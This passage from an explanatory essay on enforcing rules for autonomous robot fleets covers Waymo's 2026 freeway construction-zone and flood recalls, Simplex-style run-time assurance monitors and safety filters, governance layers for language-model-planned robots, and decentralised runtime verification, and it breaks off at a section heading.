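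Rule 3, which bars robots from streets closed for works, can fall into either class, depending on what "closed" means. If it means that the street is on the city's list, the robot needs its position and a current list, and a lease can limit how old the list gets. If it means that a crew has put barriers across the street, the robot has to recognise the barriers. The two tests can give different results, since a crew may start an hour early or remove its barriers while the list still shows a closure. A city that wants robots to stay out in both cases has to require both tests and accept errors from both the list and barrier recognition.

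### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke the freeway equivalent of Rule 3. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted and later amended, is the main account of the spring events. Waymo owns all of its cars, so a recall mostly means that the company files a formal defect report and makes a change to its own fleet.

One Waymo car in Phoenix entered a freeway construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. All six failed to recognise signs that the ramp was closed and drove past them. The works were planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures.

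On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. A passenger on a trip that month told CBS News that his car had sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

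In the report, Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, started to reopen freeways to its cars on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

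The entries resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites filing 26E086, the report for the next recall, which lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November involving both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. On 6 November Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain to reduce their exposure to closed freeway lanes, but three days later three more cars entered lanes that a construction crew had closed with cones, as Infobae (2026) also reports. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company said none of the eleven entries caused a collision or an injury.

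California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and it announced the order on 17 November. It cited three cars that entered a construction zone on 5 November and another that tried to pass police vehicles the next day, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

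The DMV gives 5 November as the date for the three cars, but the recall report places three entries on 9 November. If these were separate events, the DMV's three cars are among the eight earlier entries. If they were one event with two dates, the narrower operating domain may not have failed in the way the filing suggests. Separate events seem more likely, because the filing explicitly places the last three entries after the change.

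The police vehicles were carrying out a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes how officers switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, leaving the road ahead empty while debris or an accident is cleared. To obey, a car has to recognise a situation defined only by how another vehicle moves.

### One rule, thousands of separate recognitions

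Every Waymo car was supposed to stay out of closed lanes, and a server could have sent them all that rule in the same words. But the cars did not always identify a particular ramp or row of cones as a place where the rule applied.

An on-device monitor that relies on the same perception software as the planner would also fail when that software misses the closure. It could help when the software recognises the closure but the planner drives in anyway to avoid another hazard, because the monitor would enforce the closure regardless of the hazard. Waymo's "and/or" makes it unclear how many entries were of each type, so the case does not show that an on-device check would have been useless.

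Entries were rare for any one car. If all 4,488 vehicles were in service every day, eight entries in 37 days works out to one per car every 57 years. The interval is shorter for cars that use freeways, because only five of Waymo's 15 metropolitan areas had freeway service (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A test of one car could still easily miss the problem.

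The entries also came in clusters. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same confusing closure, so a second Waymo following the first offers little protection. If copies of the software behaved differently from one another, such clusters would be smaller, but each car's mistakes would be harder to predict.

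### Barring freeways altogether

After California's order, Waymo suspended freeway driving in all its markets. A car that never enters a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, so it no longer has to recognize which freeway lanes are closed. To follow the broader rule, it needs only its position and a map that marks the freeways. An auditor can check compliance from a log of positions, without knowing where the cones were.

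The boundary also rules out every situation that lies in F but not in C, which is nearly all freeway driving. During Waymo's earlier pause in May, passengers could not take a freeway ride to San Francisco's airport over a holiday weekend (SFist, 2026). According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), losing freeways in California can change the routes, the length of rides and the cost compared with Uber or Lyft. The cars still drive on ordinary streets, which also have closed lanes, and trips that used to take the freeway now add to the traffic there.

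Waymo's change of 6 November was a compromise between the two rules. The cars kept some freeway access while the company tried to keep them away from closures. Such a limit preserves more service than a full ban, but whoever sets it has to know where the closures will be.

The DMV will lift its order once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. According to CBS News, that means evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Compliance with the ban is easy to verify, but it is much harder to establish that the cars can recognize these zones and vehicles.

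### Flooded roads

A recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles in spring 2026 shows that recognizing a hazard is not enough to keep a car out of it. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

The car had a warning that the water might be deep but could not confirm it, because a camera shows only the water's surface. A shallow puddle and a washed-out road can therefore look alike. A strict boundary would have required the car to stop in both cases. Waymo's software treated possible deep water as a reason for caution, which is sensible for a puddle but can lead to a loss of control in a flood.

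Waymo's interim remedy was again to restrict the operating domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. About a month later, SFist reports, the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and trouble with cars driving into flooded areas. A weather forecast is only a proxy for water on a particular road, so to be sure of excluding flooded streets, the operator has to exclude a wide area that includes many dry ones.

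### Better recognition and live closure data

Defenders of recognition-based boundaries can reply that these gaps will shrink. Developers can train perception software on the closures it missed, and one update then improves every car. Road authorities can also supply information that cameras lack. The Phoenix closures were planned, so somebody knew about them before the cars arrived. If a car receives that information in time, it can treat the closed ramp as part of the map and doesn't have to recognise the closure itself.

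The two sources work best together. Suppose perception misses one closure in 1,000 and the live data omit one in 20. If the errors are independent, both fail on one closure in 20,000. But a crew in a hurry may put out too few cones and also forget to report the closure. If half of the closures that perception misses are also absent from the data, both fail on one in 2,000. A car that avoids every lane that either source marks as closed will also avoid some open lanes, because reports stay in the system after crews leave.

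Waymo can also argue that a rare entry into a closed lane is tolerable if its cars are safer overall. Potter cites the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure is relevant to whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, but it measures average harm, and a crew working behind cones depends on cars staying out every time. The DMV called the entries an "imminent hazard" although Waymo reported no injuries.

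Events in 2026 support the reply only in part. Waymo's June remedy combined better recognition with better handling of planned closures, and the fleet still had eleven entries that autumn. The remedy may have prevented many others, but judging that requires knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. Live data will also help less with unplanned closures. An officer decides when to start a traffic break, and unless the police announce it electronically, the car behind has to detect it from the patrol vehicle's behavior.

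## Checks that run on the device

A robot can enforce a boundary without a server if its own sensors measure the relevant facts and it always has a safe action available. The technique, called run time assurance, uses a small, well-understood component to monitor a complicated one and take over when necessary, so nobody has to prove that the complicated one is safe.

### The Simplex architecture

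The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the standard design, known as the Simplex architecture. It combines an unproved planner with a monitor and a fallback simple enough for engineers to verify. They work together in a loop:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after that action.
3. If the fallback could still bring the machine to safety from there, the monitor sends the action to the motors.
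4. If it could not, the monitor discards the action and switches to the fallback.
5. The planner gets control back once the machine is well clear of danger.

The monitor has to switch while recovery is still possible. If it switched only when a robot was about to touch someone, the brakes would no longer help.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to replace control software on running systems. An operator who sends a new planner to 2,000 robots every two weeks has a similar problem.

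Some fighter aircraft already carry a system of this kind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected that it was about to crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The "planner" here was a person, and the system did not have to determine whether he was unconscious or had misjudged the turn, because it needed only the aircraft's motion and its distance from the ground.

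### Recoverable states and Rule 1

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the machine is breaking no rule at that moment. The safe set contains only states from which a given controller can keep the machine within the rules indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes can stop it in time.

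Rule 1 of the invented fleet requires a robot always to be able to stop before reaching a person, so the rule itself describes a set of recoverable states. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 m/s and needs 0.2 seconds to react, counting the wait for the next sensor reading, the calculation and the delay in the brakes. The designers assume that it brakes at only 1.5 m/s², half the 3 m/s² that the fleet's robots manage with good tyres. The robot then needs

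1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 m

The monitor must therefore act before the gap falls below 1.05 m. For any speed v and gap g, the recoverable set is

R = {(g, v): g ≥ 0.2v + v²/3}

At 1 m/s the robot needs only 0.53 m, so a planner that slows down near people can stay in control for longer.

The proof that the robot never leaves R has three steps. The robot starts in R, for instance parked in the depot. The monitor lets an action through only if the next state is also in R. Otherwise the fallback acts, and R contains only states from which the fallback keeps the robot in R.

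This argument does not depend on the planner's weights, memory or random numbers, so it applies equally to a planner that samples, one that has learned on its own streets and one that engineers installed last night. Engineers still have to verify the monitor and the fallback for each type of hardware, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that they need not do so again when the planner changes. They also warn that run time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the planner. With the monitor in place, a robot whose planner steered it towards every passer-by would still obey Rule 1, but it would deliver very few parcels.

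The most serious objection is that the proof is about a model of the robot, which may be wrong. On icy paving that allows only 0.8 m/s² of braking, the robot needs 1.71 m to stop. If the monitor triggers braking only when the gap is down to 1.05 m, the robot is still moving at about 1 m/s when it reaches the person.

The calculation also assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers 1.68 m in the 1.2 seconds it needs to react and stop, so the monitor would have to act when the person is 2.73 m away.

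Designers can protect against such errors by predicting a range of possible next states instead of one and requiring all of them to be recoverable. This restores the guarantee for every error inside the assumed range, but the robot has to keep further away from people. A robot that needs 2.73 m of clear space would hardly move on a busy pavement. At 0.5 m/s it would need only about 0.93 m, even with the person walking towards it, so a lower speed limit near people makes the stricter check workable. When pavements are icy, the operator may do better to keep the robots indoors.

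### Safety filters and the barrier condition

Simplex switches abruptly, so the planner may have full control at a gap of 1.06 m and the robot may brake hard a moment later. A safety filter instead changes the planner's action as little as possible. If the planner proposes acceleration aₚ, the filter chooses the permitted acceleration a that minimises (a − aₚ)².

One way to define the permitted actions is with a control barrier function h, a number that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. For Rule 1, h can be the distance left over after subtracting the stopping distance from the gap:

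h = g − (0.2v + v²/3)

The barrier condition limits how fast this margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 2 m may shrink at up to 2 m per second, a margin of 0.1 m at up to 0.1 m per second, and a margin of zero not at all. The margin therefore satisfies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative if it starts positive.

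When a person is standing still ahead, the gap shrinks at speed v, and accelerating also lengthens the stopping distance. At v = 1.5 m/s, dh/dt = −1.5 − 1.2a. With α = 1, the condition becomes a ≤ (h − 1.5)/1.2.

| Gap to the person | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.15 m | 2.10 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2.55 m | 1.50 m | 0 |
| 1.65 m | 0.60 m | −0.75 m/s² |
| 1.05 m | 0 | −1.25 m/s² |

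If the planner commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² when the gap is 1.65 m, the filter brakes at 0.75 m/s² instead. If the planner commands braking at 1 m/s², the filter does not change the command. The required braking never exceeds the assumed limit of 1.5 m/s², so the robot can always brake as hard as the filter requires. This calculation assumes commands take effect immediately and keeps the 0.2-second term as a reserve for delay.

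A larger α lets the planner act freely for longer. With α = 3, the robot could still accelerate slightly at 1.65 m, but it would then brake later and harder, with less time to correct a bad measurement.

A suitable h is much harder to find for a machine with many joints, or for one that has to obey several limits at once. A robot may have to brake for a person in front and keep moving because of a cyclist behind. The designers have to decide beforehand which limit the filter should prioritize if no action satisfies both.

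### Checking the fallback at run time

Ordinary Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance. This proof is manageable for braking on a pavement but difficult for an aircraft surrounded by others, or for a fallback that uses a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with a check of each escape plan before the machine relies on it.

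The monitor always stores one complete plan that it has already checked. At each step, the planner proposes a command, and a second controller, also unproved, writes a plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe. The monitor simulates the new plan. If the new plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan. The machine then carries out the next command in the stored plan.

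Suppose a delivery robot has stored the plan "drive on for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a standstill". After it completes the first part, a person steps into view. The planner's new plan is to drive on for another 0.1 seconds, but the simulation shows that the robot could then no longer stop in time. The monitor rejects the new plan, and the robot continues with the old one, whose next command is to brake. The stored plan must remain safe after a person appears, so the model has to allow for that possibility.

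A stored plan has to be permanently safe. Under any disturbance the model allows, the machine must break no rule while it follows the plan, or if it then repeats the last command for ever. For example, a plan to stay parked on a pavement can meet this standard.

Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. The first shows that if the machine starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one, the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers produce. A monitor that rejected every new plan would satisfy this theorem but be useless, so the second theorem gives conditions that guarantee the planner keeps control throughout: all the planner's commands are recoverable, the second controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

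Checking on the device requires more computation there. For a machine subject to disturbances, the monitor has to calculate every state the machine might reach, which takes longer than running one simulation. A slow processor would interrupt the planner more often but would not make the machine unsafe. Like a proof done in advance, the check depends on an accurate physical model.

Both case studies are simulations. In one, robots start at equal distances around a circle and cross to the opposite side without colliding. In the other, neural networks guide a group of F-16s across a circle. With the networks alone, two aircraft collided. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

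The robot study uses centralised controllers that plan for the whole group. A robot without a connection could not get a plan from them, but it could still check its own escape plan.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on physical machines. Their first was a rotary inverted pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a freely swinging pole upright. A small neural network controlled it, and a simple linear controller served as the fallback.

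The monitor used four measurements: the angles of the arm and pole and the speeds at which those angles were changing. If x is the list of these numbers and P a matrix calculated for the fallback, the monitor treats the pendulum as recoverable when

xᵀPx < 1

The monitor switched to the fallback when the value reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the value dropped below 0.1. Without the gap between these thresholds, the controllers might have alternated rapidly. When a researcher pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole, and the network then took over again.

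The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and also checked that the network's answers were fresh, so a late answer could trigger the fallback. Over 10,000 measurements, the longest delay was 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4 milliseconds available.

The theoretical guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state, because one bad command could move the pendulum straight from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because of limited time and computing power. They report that such a jump never occurred in extensive experiments, and their estimate of the recoverable set was deliberately cautious. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no unrecoverable states inside the estimated set, though they note that this kind of sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

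The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 20 m long and 2 m wide. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person gave permission to continue. The researchers set the distances for these steps by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. In a test near its maximum speed of about 3 m/s, the rover stopped before reaching the wall.

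The researchers then threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In another test, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover swerved more, but the speed limits kept it from colliding, and it reached the end of the corridor.

These demonstrations show that the mechanism can work despite wheel slip and computing delays, but the study does not report enough repeated runs to estimate a failure rate. The safety distances to the sides were smaller than a cautious design would need, because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in the narrow corridor. The smaller distances were enough at the network's normal speed of up to 1 m/s.

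The monitor also has to keep working if the planner's software crashes or somebody attacks it. The rover ran the two in separate virtual machines on one computer. The monitor's virtual machine controlled the motors and had no internet access. The chip maker NVIDIA describes a stronger separation in its product for robots, which has a safety processor with its own power supply, clock and connections, physically isolated from the main computer. Either arrangement protects the monitor from many software faults, but the operator still needs proof that the monitor on a distant robot is intact.

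### Faulty sensors

On the rover, the network and the monitor received the same lidar distances. If the laser passed through a glass door, both would treat the corridor as clear. Separating their software or adding 20 cm of clearance would not help.

A second type of sensor can help if it fails in different circumstances. Ultrasound reflects off glass, for example. If the monitor uses the shorter of the two measured distances, it misses the door only when both sensors do. But a false echo in either sensor can stop the robot. Suppose each sensor produces one false echo per 100 hours, and 2,000 robots work ten hours a day. The fleet would make about 200 unnecessary stops a day with one sensor per robot and about 400 with two.

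With three sensors, the monitor can use the middle of the three distances, so one faulty reading does no harm, whether it is too high or too low. This works less well in heavy rain or fog, which can disturb several sensors at once.

A staged fallback reduces the time lost to false alarms. When only one sensor reports an obstacle, the robot can slow to 0.5 m/s, at which it needs 0.18 m to stop for a stationary obstacle. A false echo that disappears within a second causes very little delay. If the reading persists, the robot stops.

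### Reducing unnecessary stops

Cautious monitors can interrupt so much useful work that operators are tempted to loosen them. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by letting the planner and the monitor exchange information.

Their starting point is an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which adds a separate lidar obstacle detector to a car's AI. The detector uses geometry instead of machine learning. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

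y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 m, the detector is certain to find a 30 cm obstacle at up to 10 m. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² must then travel no faster than about 8.4 m/s to be sure of stopping. The guarantee covers only the existence of obstacles, not their type.

Perception Simplex stops the car completely even for some obstacles in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries, so it can release the throttle instead of stopping the car when an obstacle is outside the car's lane.

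Bansal and colleagues compared the designs in the driving simulator CARLA, running each configuration ten times. They replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road, so the AI behaved as if it had missed the obstacle.

| System | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
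| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

With either safety design, the car failed to complete any route with an obstacle in its own lane, because each run ended once the car stopped. In a separate test in another simulator, nuPlan, the safety layer sent the obstacle's location to the planner, which could then plan a path around it, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes. The researchers never tested the two directions of communication together in one car.

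The better completion rate comes with a new dependence on the AI. The proof still covers a missed obstacle if lane detection is correct. When lane and obstacle detection both fail, the probability of a system failure is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex. Here f₁ is the probability that a lane error alone causes failure, f₂ is the same for an obstacle error, and f₃ is the probability that the lane error also misleads the safety layer. The added risk, which the paper calls marginal, depends on these values. With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability of failure is 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with the AI alone.

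The paper allows the safety layer to use lane detection because it counts lane detection and obstacle detection as independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. But both use the same cameras and lidar, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both at once even though they meet this definition of independence. The analysis doesn't cover this case or a child running into the road, because it assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still.

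### High-level commands and language models

A monitor that prevents collisions does not enforce a service area or a street closure. Tsai and Hariri (2026) demonstrated this in a driving simulation in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. They gave a car faulty high-level commands that made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up its fuel allowance. They tested each method in 108 runs with varying traffic and routes.

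A Simplex monitor for collisions and road edges detected none of these faults, and the car completed its mission in 44% of runs, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also checked whether the mission was still possible raised the completion rate to 73%. Violations of the restricted zone fell from 0.31 to 0.15 per run.

The timing of the check made a large difference. A monitor that applied the mission rules only to the car's present state detected 41% of the faults but left the success rate at 44%, because it often intervened too late. The better monitor predicted the results of each command several steps ahead and detected 59%. But its forecast covered only those steps, and a state that looks acceptable for ten steps may lead to an unavoidable violation on the eleventh. A plan that stays safe indefinitely, as in Black-Box Simplex, would remove that risk if the monitor could find one.

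High-level commands matter more as developers use language models to plan robots' tasks. A model might tell a robot to fetch a cup, for example, while separate programs move its arm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex layer around systems that contain these models. It also recommends that perception software report "unknown" when its information is unreliable, so that other components do not treat a guess as a fact. The paper is a research agenda and does not test a robot.

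Qin and colleagues built a governance layer for such robots and tested it in simulation. The layer checks each proposed action before it starts and can allow it, refuse it, ask a person or change it, for example by slowing an arm. It then monitors the robot during the action, which matters because a person may enter the workspace after the layer approves it.

Over 1,000 randomised trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Every action had to pass through the checks, so the rules must have failed to block the remaining 3.8%. When conditions changed during an action, the layer cut how often the robot continued unsafely from 100% of cases to 22.2%. It recovered in 90.7% of cases.

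The governance layer detected 61.3% of violations during execution. The comparison systems, which only checked plans beforehand, detected none, though they blocked unauthorised actions about as well. The 61.3% is weak evidence about real robots because the researchers chose the chance of detecting each violation, using 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in equal shares, an average of 60%. When they set the chance to 100%, the detection rate rose to 96.4%. The experiment shows how much a good detector would help if someone built one.

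Qin and colleagues cite a result in which RoboGuard, a plan-checking system, reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. At that rate, a fleet that would carry out 100,000 unsafe plans a year without the system could still carry out up to about 2,700 with it. A Simplex monitor on the motors would add protection against collisions, because its proof holds whether a language model or another program chose the movement.

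### Choosing a safe fallback

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the fallback. A robot that can only brake has fewer recoverable states than one that can also steer around an obstacle, but steering would be harder to verify. Engineers also have to decide where the machine should end up.

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over before stopping, and that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site. Fast aircraft in a group could fly in circles that do not cross. Circling this way is permanently safe in a model that leaves out fuel, but in reality it only gives people time to intervene.

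For a drone, the recoverable set has to account for battery charge. Suppose a drone has 240 seconds of battery left and the nearest landing site is 1,800 m away. At 10 m/s it needs 180 seconds to get there and another 30 to descend, so it can land in time. If a headwind slows it to 8 m/s, the total rises to 255 seconds and the battery runs out before it lands. The monitor should therefore turn the drone back early enough for it to land in the strongest headwind that its operating domain allows.

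If a delivery robot's planner fails halfway across a road, braking at once leaves the robot in front of traffic, so the monitor can prepare a staged fallback:

- **Before the crossing:** the robot stays on the pavement unless it has a checked path to the far kerb.
- **On the crossing:** if the planner fails, a simple controller follows that path and parks beyond the kerb.
- **With something in the way:** the robot brakes, switches on its warning lights and continues when its sensors show that the path is clear.

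This keeps the robot out of the road in more cases, but a car may still appear after the robot has entered. The San Francisco blackout showed that stopped vehicles can block other people, so a fallback that is safe for one robot may be a poor choice when hundreds use it.

The fallback's own parts may fail too. Bansal and colleagues note that Simplex designs assume that the brakes work. A second brake that a spring applies when the power fails would protect against a dead battery or a broken wire, but not against ice.

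### Updating the monitor

The monitor also changes, though less often than the planner. A new type of tyre alters the braking distance, a new sensor has different errors, and engineers find mistakes in their own code. Each change may invalidate part of the proof, so engineers have to verify the affected part again for every type of hardware that uses it. A faulty monitor update could disable the same protection on all 2,000 robots.

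The operator can reduce this risk by installing updates only while a robot is parked. The proof requires the robot to start in a recoverable state, and a parked robot should be in one under both the old and new versions. The robot can then run both monitors for a trial period and carry out an action only if both accept it. If they use the same fallback, the robot stays within the rule as long as at least one monitor is correct.

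Running the old and new monitors together takes more computing power and may cause more stops. It also delays the benefit of an update that loosens an overly strict monitor, though an update that tightens an overly permissive one still takes effect on the first day.

Conservative settings can make updates less frequent. If the monitor assumes 1.5 m/s² of braking on every robot, the operator can fit different tyres without changing the software, as long as they achieve at least that much. Robots with better tyres will stop earlier than they need to, but all of them can use the same verified monitor.

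## Rules about the fleet as a whole

Rule 4 of the invented fleet allows at most 20 robots in the station square. Suppose 19 are there when two more approach from opposite sides and both lose their connection. Each last received a count of 19, adds itself to get 20, and drives in. The square now holds 21 robots, although both acted correctly on the information they had. An on-device check would have approved both entries because it would have used the same outdated count and limit. If 40 disconnected robots did this, the square could hold 59.

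*Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018), an overview of data structures whose copies can change separately and merge later, relates such outdated readings to the CAP theorem. A short delay is enough to cause them, so two connected robots that each keep their own count can both enter within the same half-second.

Diekert and Muscholl (2012) give a formal version of the problem in *On distributed monitoring of asynchronous systems*. One process can perform action a, another can perform action b, and action c requires both. The processes can enforce "no two c's in a row" themselves, because each remembers its last action and can refuse to join a second c. They can't enforce "no a in parallel with b", because each action is allowed on its own and neither process can observe that the other is acting at the same time. They can discover the overlap only when they next exchange information.

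### Combining partial observations

In decentralised monitoring, each device has a local monitor, and the monitors exchange observations until one can reach a verdict on the whole system. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018) uses three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive.

Suppose a footbridge can hold only one of two robots, A and B, at a time. The rule is ¬(a ∧ b), where a means "A is on the bridge" and b means "B is on the bridge". If A's monitor observes in round 7 that A is not on the bridge, the rule holds for that round whatever B is doing, so the verdict is true. If A is on the bridge, the rule reduces to ¬b, and the verdict stays inconclusive until B's observation for round 7 arrives.

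The monitors label each observation with its round and merge their records so that the result is the same even if messages arrive out of order or twice. El-Hokayem and Falcone assume that every message eventually arrives, that no monitor sends false information and that all devices use the same round numbers.

A monitor does not always need all 2,000 observations to check Rule 4. It can return false once it has received observations of 21 robots in the square in the same round, or true once it has received observations of 1,980 robots elsewhere in that round. In either case, the verdict is about a round that has already passed.

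### What asynchronous monitors cannot decide

*Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) drops the assumption of shared rounds. Its monitors communicate through shared memory and have no common clock. Any monitor may pause for any length of time, and all but one may crash, so no monitor can safely wait for another. The monitored system is a black box that may behave in any way.

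Castañeda and Rodríguez prove that, under these assumptions, monitors can decide a property only if it does not depend on the real-time order of events on different devices. A property is "real-time oblivious" if, whenever a run complies, it still complies after any reordering of events in a finite opening stretch that keeps each device's own events in sequence.

A version of Rule 4 with room for one robot fails it:

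- **Compliant run:** A enters, A leaves, B enters, B leaves.
- **Violating run:** A enters, B enters, A leaves, B leaves.

Each robot's own log reads "entered, left" in both runs. The proof relies on the fact that no device can observe the exact moment of an event on another device. If two neighbouring events on different devices swap places, every monitor can go through the same steps and give the same verdicts, so the monitors must be wrong about one of the two runs.

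Adding verdicts such as "maybe" or "probably" does not help, because the monitors would still give the same verdicts in both runs. More powerful operations on the shared memory do not help either.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. A robot with a reasonably accurate clock can record when it entered, which a fully asynchronous model does not allow for. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition, so a property can pass the reordering test and still be undecidable in the strict sense.

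### Weaker verdicts and indirect monitoring

A property can pass the test and still have no strict verdict. Suppose the robots share a counter of deliveries. Its readings may lag, but once deliveries stop, they must all eventually reach the right total. If one robot has made a delivery and the counter still reads 0, the counter may be slow or stuck forever. A monitor that reports a violation now could be wrong, but if it waits to be certain, it will never report a stuck counter.

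Castañeda and Rodríguez therefore define a weaker kind of decision, in which each monitor reports "no" only finitely many times if the run is correct and infinitely many times if it is incorrect. They give an algorithm that does this for the counter. The reports give the operator a useful warning, but the operator can never be certain that the latest "no" is final. In a variant with three verdicts, monitors report "maybe" when they lack conclusive evidence, never report "no" about a correct run and never report "yes" about an incorrect one.

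Their other remedy, indirect monitoring, adds a little code around the system. Each device announces an operation before starting it and reads everyone's announcements after finishing. From these records, the monitors reconstruct a history that may differ from the real one, though no device could tell the two apart. The monitors are allowed to report a violation that did not happen in this run if the reconstructed history proves that the system could have produced one. This works for linearizability, the requirement that operations on shared data appear to take effect one at a time, in an order consistent with real time. But one kind of shared ledger remains undecidable even with both remedies combined.

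A similar precaution would help with Rule 4. If each robot announces its visit before it enters and signs off after it has left, the announced visit always contains the real one. The fleet has therefore kept the rule as long as no more than 20 announced visits overlap, and may have broken it if more do. A robot without a connection can't announce its visit, so it would have to stay out.

### Monitoring with nearly synchronised clocks

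Timestamps are enough to determine the order of most events. If the robots' clocks agree to within 0.1 seconds, and robot A logged its exit at 12:00:05 and robot B logged its entry at 12:00:09, the two visits did not overlap. The order is uncertain only when events are closer together than the clock error.

*Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks* (Danielsson and Sánchez, 2023) studies monitors with nearly synchronised clocks. It assumes that messages may take any length of time but always arrive, and that no device crashes. In its example of a smart building, a monitor in each room calculates how sharply the temperature has risen, and a central monitor combines the results into a fire alarm. Each value belongs to a known time, so the central monitor can wait for a late message and still put it in the right place. It has to store unfinished calculations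 while it waits, but Danielsson and Sánchez show that for a suitable class of rules, the memory needed stays bounded if the delays are bounded.

Tests of the method used recorded data from three building projects and a factory, with invented rules and network delays. When every message took the same short time, results were available after two to four rounds. A simulated network failure left the median wait unchanged but raised the longest wait to about 100 rounds, or about 50 minutes with one measurement every 30 seconds.

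The researchers also tried an older method that requires every message to take equally long, so they had to treat the network as if it were always at its slowest. Results then took 558 rounds, about 30 times as long as with the new method. Waiting only for late messages is clearly better, but the operator would still learn about the twenty-first robot some time after it entered the square.

### Preventing a violation instead of detecting it

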